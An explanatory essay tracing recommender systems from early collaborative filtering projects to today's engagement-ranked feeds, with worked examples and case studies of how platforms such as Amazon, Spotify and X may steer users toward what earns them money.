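# When recommender systems stop helping users and start manipulating them

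## How recommender systems began as help with too much information

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a particular user, usually from data about past behaviour. Such systems pick the next video on YouTube, order the posts on X and Facebook, suggest products on Amazon and choose much of the music that people hear on Spotify. Researchers built the first ones in the early 1990s for people who had more mail and news than they could read. Most of the large ones now belong to companies that earn more when users stay longer or buy particular things, and critics and regulators accuse some of these companies of manipulating users. Judging that accusation requires some idea of what plain help would look like. The early systems can provide one because their designers wrote down whom they meant to help and how.

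### Mail, news and music

Recommender systems began as a way to deal with too much email. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) described Tapestry, an experimental mail system built at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center because people there were overwhelmed by a growing number of documents. Tapestry could search the text of a message, as other mail filters did. Its designers thought people judge documents more reliably than software does, so they also let readers attach notes to what they read and write filters that used other readers' notes. They called this collaborative filtering. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the interesting articles from a busy Unix discussion group but has no time to read everything. She knows that Smith, Jones and O'Brien read the whole group and reply to the better articles, so she asks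 Tapestry for the ones those three have replied to.

That user wrote her own rule and could change it whenever she liked. She also had to know whose judgement to trust, which is easy among colleagues in one laboratory but hard among strangers. GroupLens, a project at MIT and the University of Minnesota, automated that choice. It served Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion boards that by 1994 had more than 8,000 groups and carried over 100 megabytes of text a day. The 1994 paper *GroupLens*, by Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, reports that almost everyone complained about the noise and that some readers gave up on Usenet altogether. GroupLens readers marked each article from 1 to 5. A rating server then worked out which readers had agreed in the past, and used the marks of like-minded readers to predict how much each person would enjoy an article they had not yet opened. The prediction appeared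 beside the title as a number, a letter grade or a bar.

Several details of the design kept users in control. Readers could rate under a pseudonym. Each news-reading program could use the predictions differently, and one left the articles in their usual order and added a column of scores. Anyone could write a competing rating server. Readers were advised to give "the rating you wish GroupLens had predicted for this article", and a reader who rated dishonestly would mostly spoil the predictions she received.

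Recommender systems next expanded into music. *Social Information Filtering* (Shardanand and Maes, 1995) described Ringo, a service at the MIT Media Lab that people used by email or over the early web. New users received a list of 125 artists and rated the ones they knew from 1 ("Pass the earplugs") to 7. Ringo could then suggest artists they would enjoy, list artists they would hate, or predict their score for any artist they named. It opened in July 1994 with notices in four Usenet groups, passed 1,000 users within a month and had 2,100 by September. Shardanand and Maes presented it as automated word of mouth that drew on the opinions of thousands of people instead of a few friends.

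Pattie Maes put the idea more broadly in a 1994 article, "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload". Its abstract, reproduced in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, compares such software to a "personal assistant" that learns from its user and from other users' agents. The article covered agents for sorting mail, scheduling meetings, filtering news and choosing books or music. According to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes on the article, Maes thought any such agent must solve two problems. The first is competence, or how the agent learns when and how to help. The second is trust, or how to make the user comfortable handing over the task. The comparison to a personal assistant implies that the software works for its user.

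### How a prediction works

Collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the ratings or behaviour of people with similar tastes. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy have all rated three films from 1 to 5, and Bob and Cy have also seen a fourth film, which Ann has not.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Average of films 1–3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | ? |
| Bob | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
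| Cy | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

First, the system subtracts each person's average from their ratings to find which films they liked more or less than usual. For films 1 to 3, this gives −2, 0 and +2 for Ann, −1, 0 and +1 for Bob, and 0, +1 and −1 for Cy.

Next it measures how similar Ann's tastes are to each of the others' with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 (opposite tastes) and +1 (matching tastes). It multiplies the two people's figures for each film, adds up the products, and divides the total by the square root of the product of their two sums of squares. For Ann and Bob that is (2 + 0 + 2) / √(8 × 2) = 4/4 = 1.0. For Ann and Cy it is (0 + 0 − 2) / √(8 × 2) = −2/4 = −0.5.

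The prediction starts from Ann's average and adds a weighted average of how far the others' opinions of film 4 lie from their own averages, with similarity as the weight:

prediction = Ann's average + (sum of similarity × deviation) / (sum of similarities, ignoring minus signs)

Bob rated film 4 two points above his average and Cy rated it one point below his, so the prediction is 3 + (1.0 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1)) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 3 + 2.5/1.5, or about 4.7. Cy's dislike of the film raises Ann's predicted score because Cy tends to dislike what Ann likes. Bob counts as a perfect match even though his ratings vary less than Ann's. The calculation uses only people's ratings of films, not what a cinema or studio would earn if Ann bought a ticket.

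Collaborative filtering assumes that people who agreed before will agree again, which was open to doubt from the start. Resnick and colleagues cited an earlier study of five people reading newswire articles, which found almost no correlation between their preferences. They answered that five people may be too few to include a good match, and that two readers can agree about technical articles but disagree about jokes, so their servers kept separate ratings for each newsgroup. Other weaknesses were harder to fix. An article that nobody has rated gets no prediction, and one that the first few readers dislike may never reach the people who would have loved it.

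Ringo provided a better test. Shardanand and Maes took the profiles of 1,000 users, hid a fifth of each person's ratings and tried to predict them from the rest. Their baseline, which predicted each artist's average score for everybody, missed by 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. Their best personalised method was only slightly better, missing by 1.1. The gap was much wider for artists people loved or hated, where recommendations matter most. For these, the baseline missed by 1.8 points and the personalised method by 1.2. Users sent complaints in the first weeks, but later letters described Ringo as "unnervingly accurate". GroupLens had less evidence at first, with only four people in its Minnesota pilot, though Miller, Riedl and Konstan later ran a seven-week trial with 250 users and more than 20,000 articles. Tests like Shardanand and Maes's measure how well a system predicts ratings,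 but not whether people end up better informed or happier with their music.

The designers themselves saw risks. Resnick and colleagues asked whether readers who saw only what their peers liked would split the "global village" into isolated tribes. Maes later told the online magazine Edge that nobody should let an agent choose all their news, because the selection would grow narrower and leave the reader with tunnel vision. Both concerns were about software that helped its users too well, not software that served somebody else.

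### A name and a market

The name dates from 1997, when Resnick and Varian (1997), in *Recommender Systems*, preferred it to "collaborative filtering" because the people who supply opinions may not knowingly collaborate with those who receive them, and because a system may point out good items as well as remove bad ones. Alexandru Mateescu, a doctoral candidate in philosophy, argues in 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (2026) that people associate a recommendation with expertise and trust, so the label makes the software seem like an adviser and draws attention away from its influence. "Preference shapers", one of his alternatives, would have prompted different questions. He is probably right about the effect of the word, but Resnick and Varian gave technical reasons for choosing it. Although the businesses that use these systems have since changed, the name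 was a fair description in 1997, when the systems Resnick and Varian were describing passed on recommendations from some people to others.

Only two years later, Soboroff, Nicholas and Pazzani reported in *Workshop on Recommender Systems* that projects such as GroupLens had become successful commercial ventures and that internet shops now considered recommendations necessary. Members of the GroupLens team had founded Net Perceptions in 1996 to sell the technique to retailers, including Amazon. Maes co-founded Firefly, one of the first companies to sell personalisation, and Microsoft bought it in 1998.

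Amazon soon developed its own method, which its engineers Greg Linden, Brent Smith and Jeremy York described in 2003. Comparing each shopper with millions of others takes too long while a page is loading, so Amazon compared products instead. For every product, it worked out in advance which other products the same customers tended to buy. When a customer returned, the site looked up the products related to those the customer had already bought or rated. Ringo's designers had already tried comparing artists instead of users. To predict how a user named Murray would rate Harry Connick Jr, they used Murray's ratings of other artists, giving the most weight to artists whose ratings tended to rise and fall with Connick's. This was perhaps slightly more accurate than comparing users, but it could make fewer predictions.

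Shops want good recommendations partly because they help retain customers. The abstract of *A Connection-Centric Survey of Recommender Systems Research* lists this purpose alongside reducing information overload, without suggesting any tension between the two. Often there is none, since people return to a bookshop that suggests books they enjoy.

The Netflix Prize shows how closely the two purposes could coincide. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, released about 100 million ratings from some 480,000 subscribers and offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict hidden ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. A team combining several groups won in 2009, after cutting the typical error from about 0.95 of a star to about 0.86. The goal, as with Ringo, was to better predict what people would say they liked. But by then Netflix was moving to streaming, and it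 never used the full winning system. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not justify the work and that streaming had changed the problem. DVD subscribers chose films to watch days later and might then rate them. With streaming, Netflix can see what people start, what they abandon after ten minutes and what they finish.

### From ratings to recorded behaviour

Ratings had always been scarce. Rating an article takes effort and mostly benefits other people, so readers have a reason to wait for somebody else to do it. The four people in the Minnesota pilot of GroupLens could not keep up with a busy newsgroup about films because none of them was willing to read even a quarter of the daily articles. They dropped the newsgroup from the test.

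Users do nothing extra to supply data about their behaviour, and recommender systems drew on such data from the beginning. The Tapestry filter that relied on Smith, Jones and O'Brien used replies they had written for their own reasons. GroupLens recorded how many seconds each reader spent on an article, although the 1994 servers did not use this figure to make predictions. In 1997 Resnick and Varian listed several systems that gathered such implicit evaluations. One collected the web addresses that people mentioned in Usenet articles, and another used people's personal bookmarks.

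In the large services that followed, recorded behaviour became the main source of evidence about users. The best-known change came at YouTube in 2012. Until then, its software had favoured videos that people clicked on, which gave uploaders a reason to write misleading titles and choose lurid preview pictures. YouTube's engineers made expected viewing time the central quantity instead, reasoning that people soon leave a video that disappoints them. Viewing time was a better measure of interest than clicks. Longer viewing also gave the company more to sell to advertisers, so the same number now served as both evidence about the viewer and a business result.

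When Ann rates a film 5 out of 5, she is telling the system how much she liked it, and she knows that her rating will affect what she sees next. If the system only records that she watched for forty minutes, its designers have to decide what that means. They may misread it, because what users do can differ a good deal from what they want.

### Inside a current feed

Outsiders can partly inspect the feed on X, formerly Twitter. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to publish the code that determines which ordinary posts and advertisements users see. A first version appeared ten days after his promise, and Musk's AI company published a larger update in May. Other large feeds differ in detail but follow roughly the same sequence of steps.

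The first stage is candidate selection. Running a large model on every post for every user would take too much computation, so less demanding programs gather a manageable set. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the set combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a machine-learning search finds elsewhere on the site. A neural network adapted from Grok, the company's chatbot model, then ranks all these posts together.

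The ranking model uses the user's history on X, which includes likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. For each candidate post, it estimates the probability of many different reactions from the user. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for reactions such as blocking the author or reporting the post, and adds up the results. The total is the post's ranking score, which decides its place in the feed.

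The weights do a great deal of the work, and they are what outsiders know least about. The 2026 publication does not appear to include them, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* points out. Twitter's 2023 release did give some. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that a like then counted for half a repost and a reply for 27 reposts. Take two invented posts, with invented chances that a certain user will react to them:

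| Reaction | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 27 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Score | | 0.205 | 0.57 |

Post B scores far higher than post A, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If a reply counted for no more than a repost, post A would score 0.075 and post B 0.05, so post A would come first. The predictions about the user are the same in both cases, and only the value the company places on a reply has changed. Companies change such values often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had already updated its published weights once since the release. The Institute also approved of the high weight the formula gave to negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", because it meant that people who gave such feedback could improve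 their feeds.

In a final stage, the system rearranges the ranked list, commonly by removing repeats or spreading out posts by the same author. Aras observes in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that X's code also inserts items after ranking, and the May 2026 release added new components for advertising.

A business goal can enter at any of these stages. The company decides which posts become candidates, which reactions the model learns to predict, how much weight each reaction gets, and what goes into the final list, including paid posts. Advertisements are the easiest case to spot because they usually carry a label, but outsiders can't tell whether the company chose a weight to lengthen visits or to find better posts.

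### A working definition of assistance

Ricci and Werthner (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, described recommender systems as applications that help people decide when they face too many alternatives and know too little about them. Because this description leaves open what counts as help, a narrower definition is useful: a recommender system assists a user when it ranks items by its best estimate of what serves the user's own aims.

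A "best estimate" can be wrong. Ringo's recommendations were poor in its first weeks, but it was still helping people because every suggestion came from an attempt to predict what they would enjoy. The user's "own aims" may be modest, such as passing half an hour on a train, and the company may make money from serving them. Amazon helps a customer when it shows the book she is most likely to value, even though it profits from the sale. By this definition, it stops helping her when it ranks a book that suits her less well higher because it earns more on it.

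GroupLens's design nearly guarantees that it meets the definition, because the servers ranked only by what readers said they liked. X's feed is harder to classify. A weight of 27 on replies would fit the definition if engineers had good evidence that people value the posts they reply to, but not if they chose the number because arguments keep people on the site. The published code would be the same in either case, so telling them apart requires knowing what the company was trying to increase and what it had learned about its users when it picked the number.

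## Steering users towards what pays the platform

A travel site steers its customers when it lists a worse hotel first because that hotel pays it more. Steering means ranking or presenting items so that users move towards what benefits the platform or a seller, beyond what their own interests support. Nearly every recommendation benefits somebody besides the user, so that benefit alone doesn't make a recommendation steering.

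A platform can profit from a recommendation and still give honest advice, as Amazon does when it shows a customer the book that suits her best. To tell such advice from steering, the platform can rank the items again as if they all earned it the same amount. If the order changes and the new order would suit the user better, the old one was steering. Outsiders usually can't run this test because they don't know what each item earns the platform or the system's estimates of what each user would like.

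Some cases stay unclear even with full information. When Netflix rented out DVDs, its software recommended a different film if the best match was out of stock. That saved the company from buying more copies, but it also meant the subscriber didn't have to wait.

Advertisers also try to steer people towards what benefits a seller, but when an advertisement is labelled, readers know that somebody paid for the space and can take that into account. A high place in a list of recommendations looks like the system's judgement of what suits them, so they have less reason to be on their guard. Labelled advertisements can still steer people if they fill the first screen and push better matches out of sight.

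### Warnings from the 1990s

Resnick, one of the inventors of GroupLens, anticipated this problem with Zeckhauser and Avery in *Roles for Electronic Brokers* (1995). They imagined a future in which people watched films on demand. One company would track a viewer's tastes and suggest a film, a second would supply it (Netflix and Amazon now do both), and a third would carry the signal. They recommended keeping the first two businesses apart, at least initially, so that bias would not creep into the suggestions, "as might well happen if the suggestion service were owned by, say, Disney". They also thought that regulators could easily let the businesses merge later but would struggle to split them up.

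Two years later Resnick and Varian warned that if anyone can contribute recommendations, the owners of content may produce "mountains of positive recommendations" for their own material and negative ones for their competitors'. A platform has good reason to fight this kind of cheating, which makes its recommendations worse and earns it nothing, but it has less reason to object when the seller pays it. Resnick and Varian also sketched business models for stand-alone recommendation services, but *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Adomavicius, 2017) reports that such services were rare twenty years later. By then most recommender systems were part of a shop or a social network, and their income depended on how the larger business made money.

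In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Google's founders, Brin and Page (1998), expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype returned a study of how phone calls distract drivers when someone searched for "cellular phone", and they doubted that a company selling phone advertisements could have justified that result to its clients. They had also noticed that a major search engine failed to return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search, and a better search engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary.

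Brin and Page, whose company Google would begin selling advertisements in 2000, worried most about hidden bias. A search engine called OpenText had reportedly sold top places in its results, and the outcry helped end it as a search engine. But a search engine could also slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and slightly lower those of their rivals. Users would find this very hard to detect, and Brin and Page thought the market would probably tolerate it.

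### Three hotels

A small addition to a score can change a ranking more than one might expect. Suppose a booking site gives every hotel two numbers between 0 and 1. Relevance is the site's estimate of how well the hotel suits a particular traveller, and commission measures how much the site earns from a booking. The site combines them:

score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × commission

The site chooses the weight w. At 0 it ranks only by what suits the traveller, and at 1 only by what it earns.

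| | Relevance | Commission | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Hotel B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Hotel C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.675 | 0.69 |

Hotel C, the worst match, moves up the ranking as w increases. Its score is 0.6 + 0.3w, while hotel A's is 0.9 − 0.8w. These are equal when 1.1w = 0.3, so C takes first place once w passes about 0.27. Relevance still has nearly three times the weight of commission at that point, so the site's engineers could truthfully say that their formula mostly rewards good matches.

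The result depends heavily on how much the commissions differ. If hotel C's commission were 0.3 instead of 0.9, it would come first only once w passed 0.67. A platform that earns about the same on everything it lists has little opportunity to steer users, even if it wants to.

Jannach and Adomavicius describe another method, which ranks products by the chance that a customer buys them multiplied by the profit on the sale. If relevance stands for the chance of a booking, hotel A scores 0.09, B 0.16 and C 0.54, so the method lists C first and A last, the reverse of the best order for the traveller. A patent, *System and method for influencing recommender system & advertising*, covers software that applies "policies" to recommendations, for example by filtering a finished list to favour whoever holds the policy.

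### Why platforms hold back

Travellers who keep ending up in hotel C may go elsewhere next time, which limits how far a site can steer them. The economists Hagiu and Jullien modelled this limit in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (2007). In their basic model, a single intermediary, such as a shopping mall or website, stands between shoppers and two shops. Each shopper prefers one of the shops, but only the intermediary knows which shop is which. Every visit takes the shopper some time or effort. The intermediary chooses q, the probability that it sends her to her preferred shop first. Otherwise it diverts her to the other shop, where she may buy something before moving on.

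Suppose a shopper gains H from visiting her preferred shop and L from visiting the other, and each visit costs her c. If c is greater than L, she would never visit the second shop on purpose. By following the intermediary's recommendation, she always reaches the preferred shop in the end, and with probability 1 − q she visits the other one on the way. That makes 2 − q visits on average, so using the intermediary is worthwhile only if

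c ≤ (H + (1 − q) × L) / (2 − q)

A lower q lowers this limit, so the people who most dislike wasting time stay away. Suppose there are 1,000 shoppers for whom H is $8 and L is $2, with visit costs spread evenly from $0 to $10. If the intermediary always sends shoppers to the right shop first (q = 1), the limit is $8 and 800 people come. Of these, 200 have visit costs so low that they go to both shops anyway. If it sends half of shoppers to the wrong shop first (q = 0.5), the limit falls to $6 and 600 people come.

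Diversion can be profitable despite the loss of those 200 customers, depending on what the shops pay. Suppose the intermediary earns $1 when a shopper visits her preferred shop and $3 when she visits the less suitable one. Honest recommendations then bring in $1,400 and diversion brings in $1,800. If the less suitable shop pays only 50 cents, honest recommendations bring in $900 and diversion $800. The intermediary never gains by setting q below 0.5, because shoppers would then do better by visiting the shop it didn't recommend.

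The model assumes that shoppers know q and that the intermediary cannot secretly change it. Both assumptions favour honesty. Hagiu and Jullien point out that if shoppers couldn't observe q, no value above one half would last, since the intermediary could always earn more by quietly diverting more people. Few users of a real platform know anything like q. The harm may also be greater than in the model, where a diverted shopper loses only time, because a traveller who books hotel C won't also stay at hotel A. But diversion can help shoppers indirectly, since a shop that receives more people with little interest in its goods may have to lower its prices.

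Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, found that platforms that charge users for access have weaker incentives to divert them from what they are looking for. A disappointed subscriber can cancel, and the platform then loses the fee as well as the sale. But a subscription service still has some incentive to steer its customers, because it saves money when they choose items that cost it less to supply.

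Jannach and Adomavicius looked for the point at which steering users stops being profitable. They took a million film ratings from MovieLens, a research site, and gave each film an invented profit averaging $2. They then recommended to each user the ten most profitable films whose predicted rating for that user was above a set minimum. Assuming every user bought one film from the list, a minimum of about 4.5 stars out of 5 raised the average profit by around half with almost no loss of accuracy. Lowering the minimum to 4 stars raised profit by more than 80% in total, while accuracy fell by less than 10%.

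Real customers can leave without buying. When Jannach and Adomavicius made purchases less likely as the predicted rating fell, profit peaked with a minimum predicted rating of about 4.5 stars. Below that, lost sales outweighed the better margins. Still, every version that took account of profit did better than recommending purely by rating, which earned $1.30 per user. The exact peak means little, because the films' profits were random and the rate at which buyers lost interest was an assumption. The general pattern is more believable. Where many items are nearly as good as the best, a company can earn a good deal more by steering customers slightly, and they may never notice.

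There is less evidence from real customers. In an email experiment that Jannach and Adomavicius review, recommendations that balanced relevance with profit earned more than ones based on content alone, and customers' trust did not fall immediately. Another study in their review found that irrelevant or biased recommendations did damage trust. Both findings are probably right, because people can only lose trust over bias they detect. Hotel C also earns the site nine times as much per booking as hotel A, so the site would need many repeat bookings from honest ranking to make up the difference.

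### What a higher place is worth

Steering by rank works only if position affects what people choose. People click most on the hotels at the top of a list, but this doesn't prove that position matters, because a decent site puts its best hotels there and people might have chosen them anyway. In a 2018 article, *The Power of Rankings*, the marketing scholar Raluca Ursu addressed this problem with data from an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some visitors hotels in random order.

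Hotels randomly placed higher in the list received more clicks, but once people had clicked on a hotel, its position had no further effect on whether they booked it. Ursu estimated that each place further down the list added the equivalent of $1.92 to the cost of looking at a hotel, less than earlier studies without random rankings had suggested. Position appears to affect which hotels people look at, not how much they like them. A traveller who opens the pages for both A and C is still likely to prefer A, so the site gains from travellers who open C and stop looking.

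Prominence may also make people less careful about price. Zhang and colleagues (2021) used an experiment that randomly varied the prices and on-screen positions of films on a telecommunications company's video-on-demand service. Customers were less sensitive to the prices of prominently placed films. The researchers used these responses to simulate different recommender systems. The system that maximised profit left customers worse off than one designed for their benefit, but no worse off than common alternatives such as lists of bestsellers or of the highest-rated films.

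### Amazon's own brands

Amazon has a motive to steer shoppers towards its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, because it sells them next to other companies' products. In 2021 The Markup, an American news organisation, examined about 3,500 popular Amazon searches. Amazon's brands and products sold only on Amazon made up about 6% of the products in the sample but appeared first about 20% of the time. Amazon answered that it did not favour its own brands in search results, and that some of the listings were merchandising placements rather than search results, a distinction most shoppers would miss.

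Amazon's own-brand products might also rank highly because they are cheap and popular. To test this, the economists Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them. Their 2023 paper, *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, compared Amazon's brands with products that were similar on measures such as price and customer ratings. Amazon's brands still ranked higher, with an advantage 30% to 60% as large as the one sellers get by paying for a sponsored place. The comparison can't rule out differences that Amazon can see and researchers can't, such as how often customers return a product.

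In a 2024 study of some eight million Amazon search results, the economist Joel Waldfogel found that Amazon's own brands ranked an average of 24 places above comparable products. In September 2023 the European Union named Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that brings a ban on favouring one's own products. Soon afterwards the advantage shrank from about 30 places to about 20, while other well-known brands kept their positions. Amazon may have had other reasons to change its rankings that autumn, but its products did not suddenly become worse, so the drop is fairly good evidence that part of the earlier advantage came from favouritism.

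The harm to shoppers is less clear. In a later field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some participants, who mostly bought similar products on Amazon instead. If the alternatives are that similar, ranking Amazon Basics batteries first when they don't deserve it does buyers little harm, though it may badly hurt the company that makes the rival batteries.

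### Spotify's Discovery Mode

Spotify lets artists pay for exposure by giving up income. Under Discovery Mode, introduced in 2020, an artist or record label picks songs to promote, and Spotify's software becomes more likely to play them on its radio stations, in some of its personalised mixes and when an album or playlist runs out. The artist pays nothing in advance, but Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from plays of the songs in those settings.

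An artist who joins needs about 43% more plays there to earn the same as before, because each play earns 70% as much (1 / 0.7 is about 1.43). That may be a good deal for an unknown band. But if every competing band joins, none gains an advantage and all earn less per play. Two members of the US House Judiciary Committee told Spotify in 2021 that they feared this race to the bottom.

For listeners, Discovery Mode resembles the hotel formula, because a song's place in the queue partly reflects that it costs Spotify less to play. Spotify replies that the artist's choice to enroll a song is only one signal among many, and that songs lose their boost if listeners skip them. If so, the weight w is small, but Spotify hasn't published it, so nobody outside the company can tell how often a worse match plays ahead of a better one.

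Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify subscriber, sued the company in November 2025. She had "long preferred music outside of the mainstream" but kept hearing Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit*. Her complaint called Discovery Mode "modern payola", after the old practice of paying radio stations to play records, and accused Spotify of passing off paid promotion as personal recommendation. She asked for a few dollars for herself and, on behalf of all American users, an order requiring Spotify to disclose when commercial considerations influence recommendations. Spotify called the claims nonsense. The company said Discovery Mode does not buy plays or affect the playlists its editors compile, and that the company discloses the programme in its app.

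Capolongo's listening is weak evidence of paid promotion. Jannach and Adomavicius note that recommender systems can concentrate sales on a few very popular items without any payment, so a queue full of Drake songs may simply result from ordinary collaborative filtering. Her complaint about disclosure doesn't depend on this evidence, but no court has ruled on that complaint. On 30 April 2026 Judge John Koeltl sent the dispute to private arbitration and dismissed the claims she had brought on behalf of other users, because she had accepted Spotify's terms when she opened her account and had kept using the service after two updates. The court case is on hold until the arbitration ends.

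The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* argues that this outcome may matter more than the allegation, because a court has now endorsed a complaint-handling system that Spotify designed. Other users can still bring individual claims. Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026), a law firm's advertisement for clients, invited Spotify users to sign up and suggested that they might be owed $500 or more. The firm has since closed the campaign to new clients.

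### The case against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. The case is mainly about monopoly. The FTC accuses Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices on other sites and of pressing them to use its delivery service. But the FTC also accuses Amazon of deliberately making its search results worse by crowding them with paid advertisements and ranking its own products above ones it knows to be better.

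A less redacted version of the complaint also alleged that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had told managers to accept more advertisements that the company classed as irrelevant, because the income outweighed the lost sales. If the FTC can prove this, it will have shown that managers knew what customers would prefer and chose to show them something else, which researchers outside a company can almost never show. Most of these advertisements were labelled, so the accusation concerns their number and what they displaced.

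The monopoly claim and the steering claim support each other. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, the loss of customers restrains the intermediary. The FTC argues that Amazon's shoppers and sellers have nowhere comparable to go, which would let Amazon fill its pages with advertisements and lose few of either. Amazon answers that the FTC misunderstands retailing, that it competes with many shops online and offline, and that the disputed practices have given customers lower prices, wider choice and faster delivery. In 2024 Judge John Chun dismissed some state-law claims but let the core of the case go ahead, and he later set a trial without a jury for February 2027.

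### In defence of commercial ranking

Search engines, social networks and video sites are expensive to run, and most of their users pay nothing, but advertisers are willing to cover the cost. This is a strong defence of advertising on free services, and the same argument is made for placing advertisements inside chatbots. The argument is much weaker for Amazon, whose customers pay for what they buy and whose sellers can pass their fees on in higher prices, and for Spotify's paying subscribers. It also doesn't justify making payments hard to see, since labelled advertisements raise money too.

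A second defence is that sellers have information about their goods that a recommender system lacks. A hotel that has just replaced its beds will still have last year's poor reviews, and a new song has no listening data to base recommendations on. A seller who expects customers to be pleased can afford to pay for a first chance, so the payment is some evidence that the seller expects this. Even Brin and Page accepted that advertisers with something "genuinely new" would always be a source of money. The defence applies to a temporary boost that ends when users lose interest, which is roughly how Spotify describes Discovery Mode. It doesn't apply to hotel C if the site already has good evidence that the hotel suits the traveller badly and the high commission only reflects a high profit margin.

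Shops have always arranged their shelves to suit themselves. Hagiu and Jullien mention supermarkets that keep bread and milk at the back, and malls that place their most popular stores far apart so that shoppers walk past the others. Manufacturers pay supermarkets for good shelf space. Few people object, partly because everyone sees the same shelves and can look at the bottom shelf. An online shop's home page or row of featured products is fairly similar to these shelves.

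The heading "recommended for you" implies that the platform chose the items with that user in mind, and she cannot see the list it would have shown her if nobody had paid for placement. The platform is like a shop assistant who recommends a particular washing machine without mentioning the bonus for selling it. Laws that require platforms to disclose paid ranking are meant to deal with this. Whether the assistant has manipulated the customer or merely been less than frank depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers still dispute.

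## When clicks and viewing time stand in for what users want

A platform can work against its users without taking money from any seller. Most large feeds rank posts and videos mainly by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, likes, viewing time and return visits. Engagement brings in advertising money, but companies also treat it as evidence of what users want.

### From use to benefit

The argument for treating engagement as a measure of value is that people's choices reveal their preferences, so a feed they use more does them more good.

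People mostly choose what they like, but some engagement involves little choice. Someone who clicks on a video because of a misleading title has not chosen what the video contains. With autoplay, the next video starts unless the viewer stops it.

Users' choices are not always good evidence of what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, so the host can't tell from the amount eaten whether the guest wants more.

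More use may not bring more benefit even when every choice is sensible. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch all six parts of a series because each part is useful, but a single short video would have helped her more.

A user can view more items in a feed and benefit less. Suppose each item is worth 1.0 to her, and the time it takes would be worth 0.8 to her if she spent it on something else. She views two items and leaves. The company then changes its ranking, and she views ten of the new items, though each is worth only 0.7 to her.

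| | Value per item | Time cost per item | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2 | +0.4 |
| New ranking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 10 | −1.0 |

Engagement has risen fivefold, while the user's gain of 0.4 has become a loss of 1.0. She may have enjoyed all ten items, but she would have got more out of spending the time elsewhere, a value the company doesn't measure.

### Two selves sharing one user

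Kleinberg and colleagues explain why somebody might keep using an app even when it leaves them worse off. In their model, each user has an impulsive self that reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self that decides whether to open the app by considering the whole visit, including what the impulsive self is likely to do.

After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive self is hooked, in which case the user goes on to the next item without making a decision. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. There is also a probability q after each item that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. If a wanted item is worth v and the time for any item costs W, an average visit works out as follows:

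items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the items the reflective self wants, and the part with p covers the extra items the user views only because she is hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

With v = 1.0, W = 0.8 and q = 0.5, a user who isn't hooked by anything views two items and gains 0.4, as under the old ranking above. The table shows how these figures change as the content becomes more moreish.

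| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +0.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | +0.2 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3, if she comes at all | −0.4 |

Raising p from 0 to one third lengthens the average visit to 2.5 items and reduces the user's gain to zero. If the company instead keeps p at 0 and raises q from 0.5 to 0.6 by offering content that stays interesting for longer, visits also average 2.5 items, but the user's gain rises to 0.5. The company can't distinguish these cases by visit length alone.

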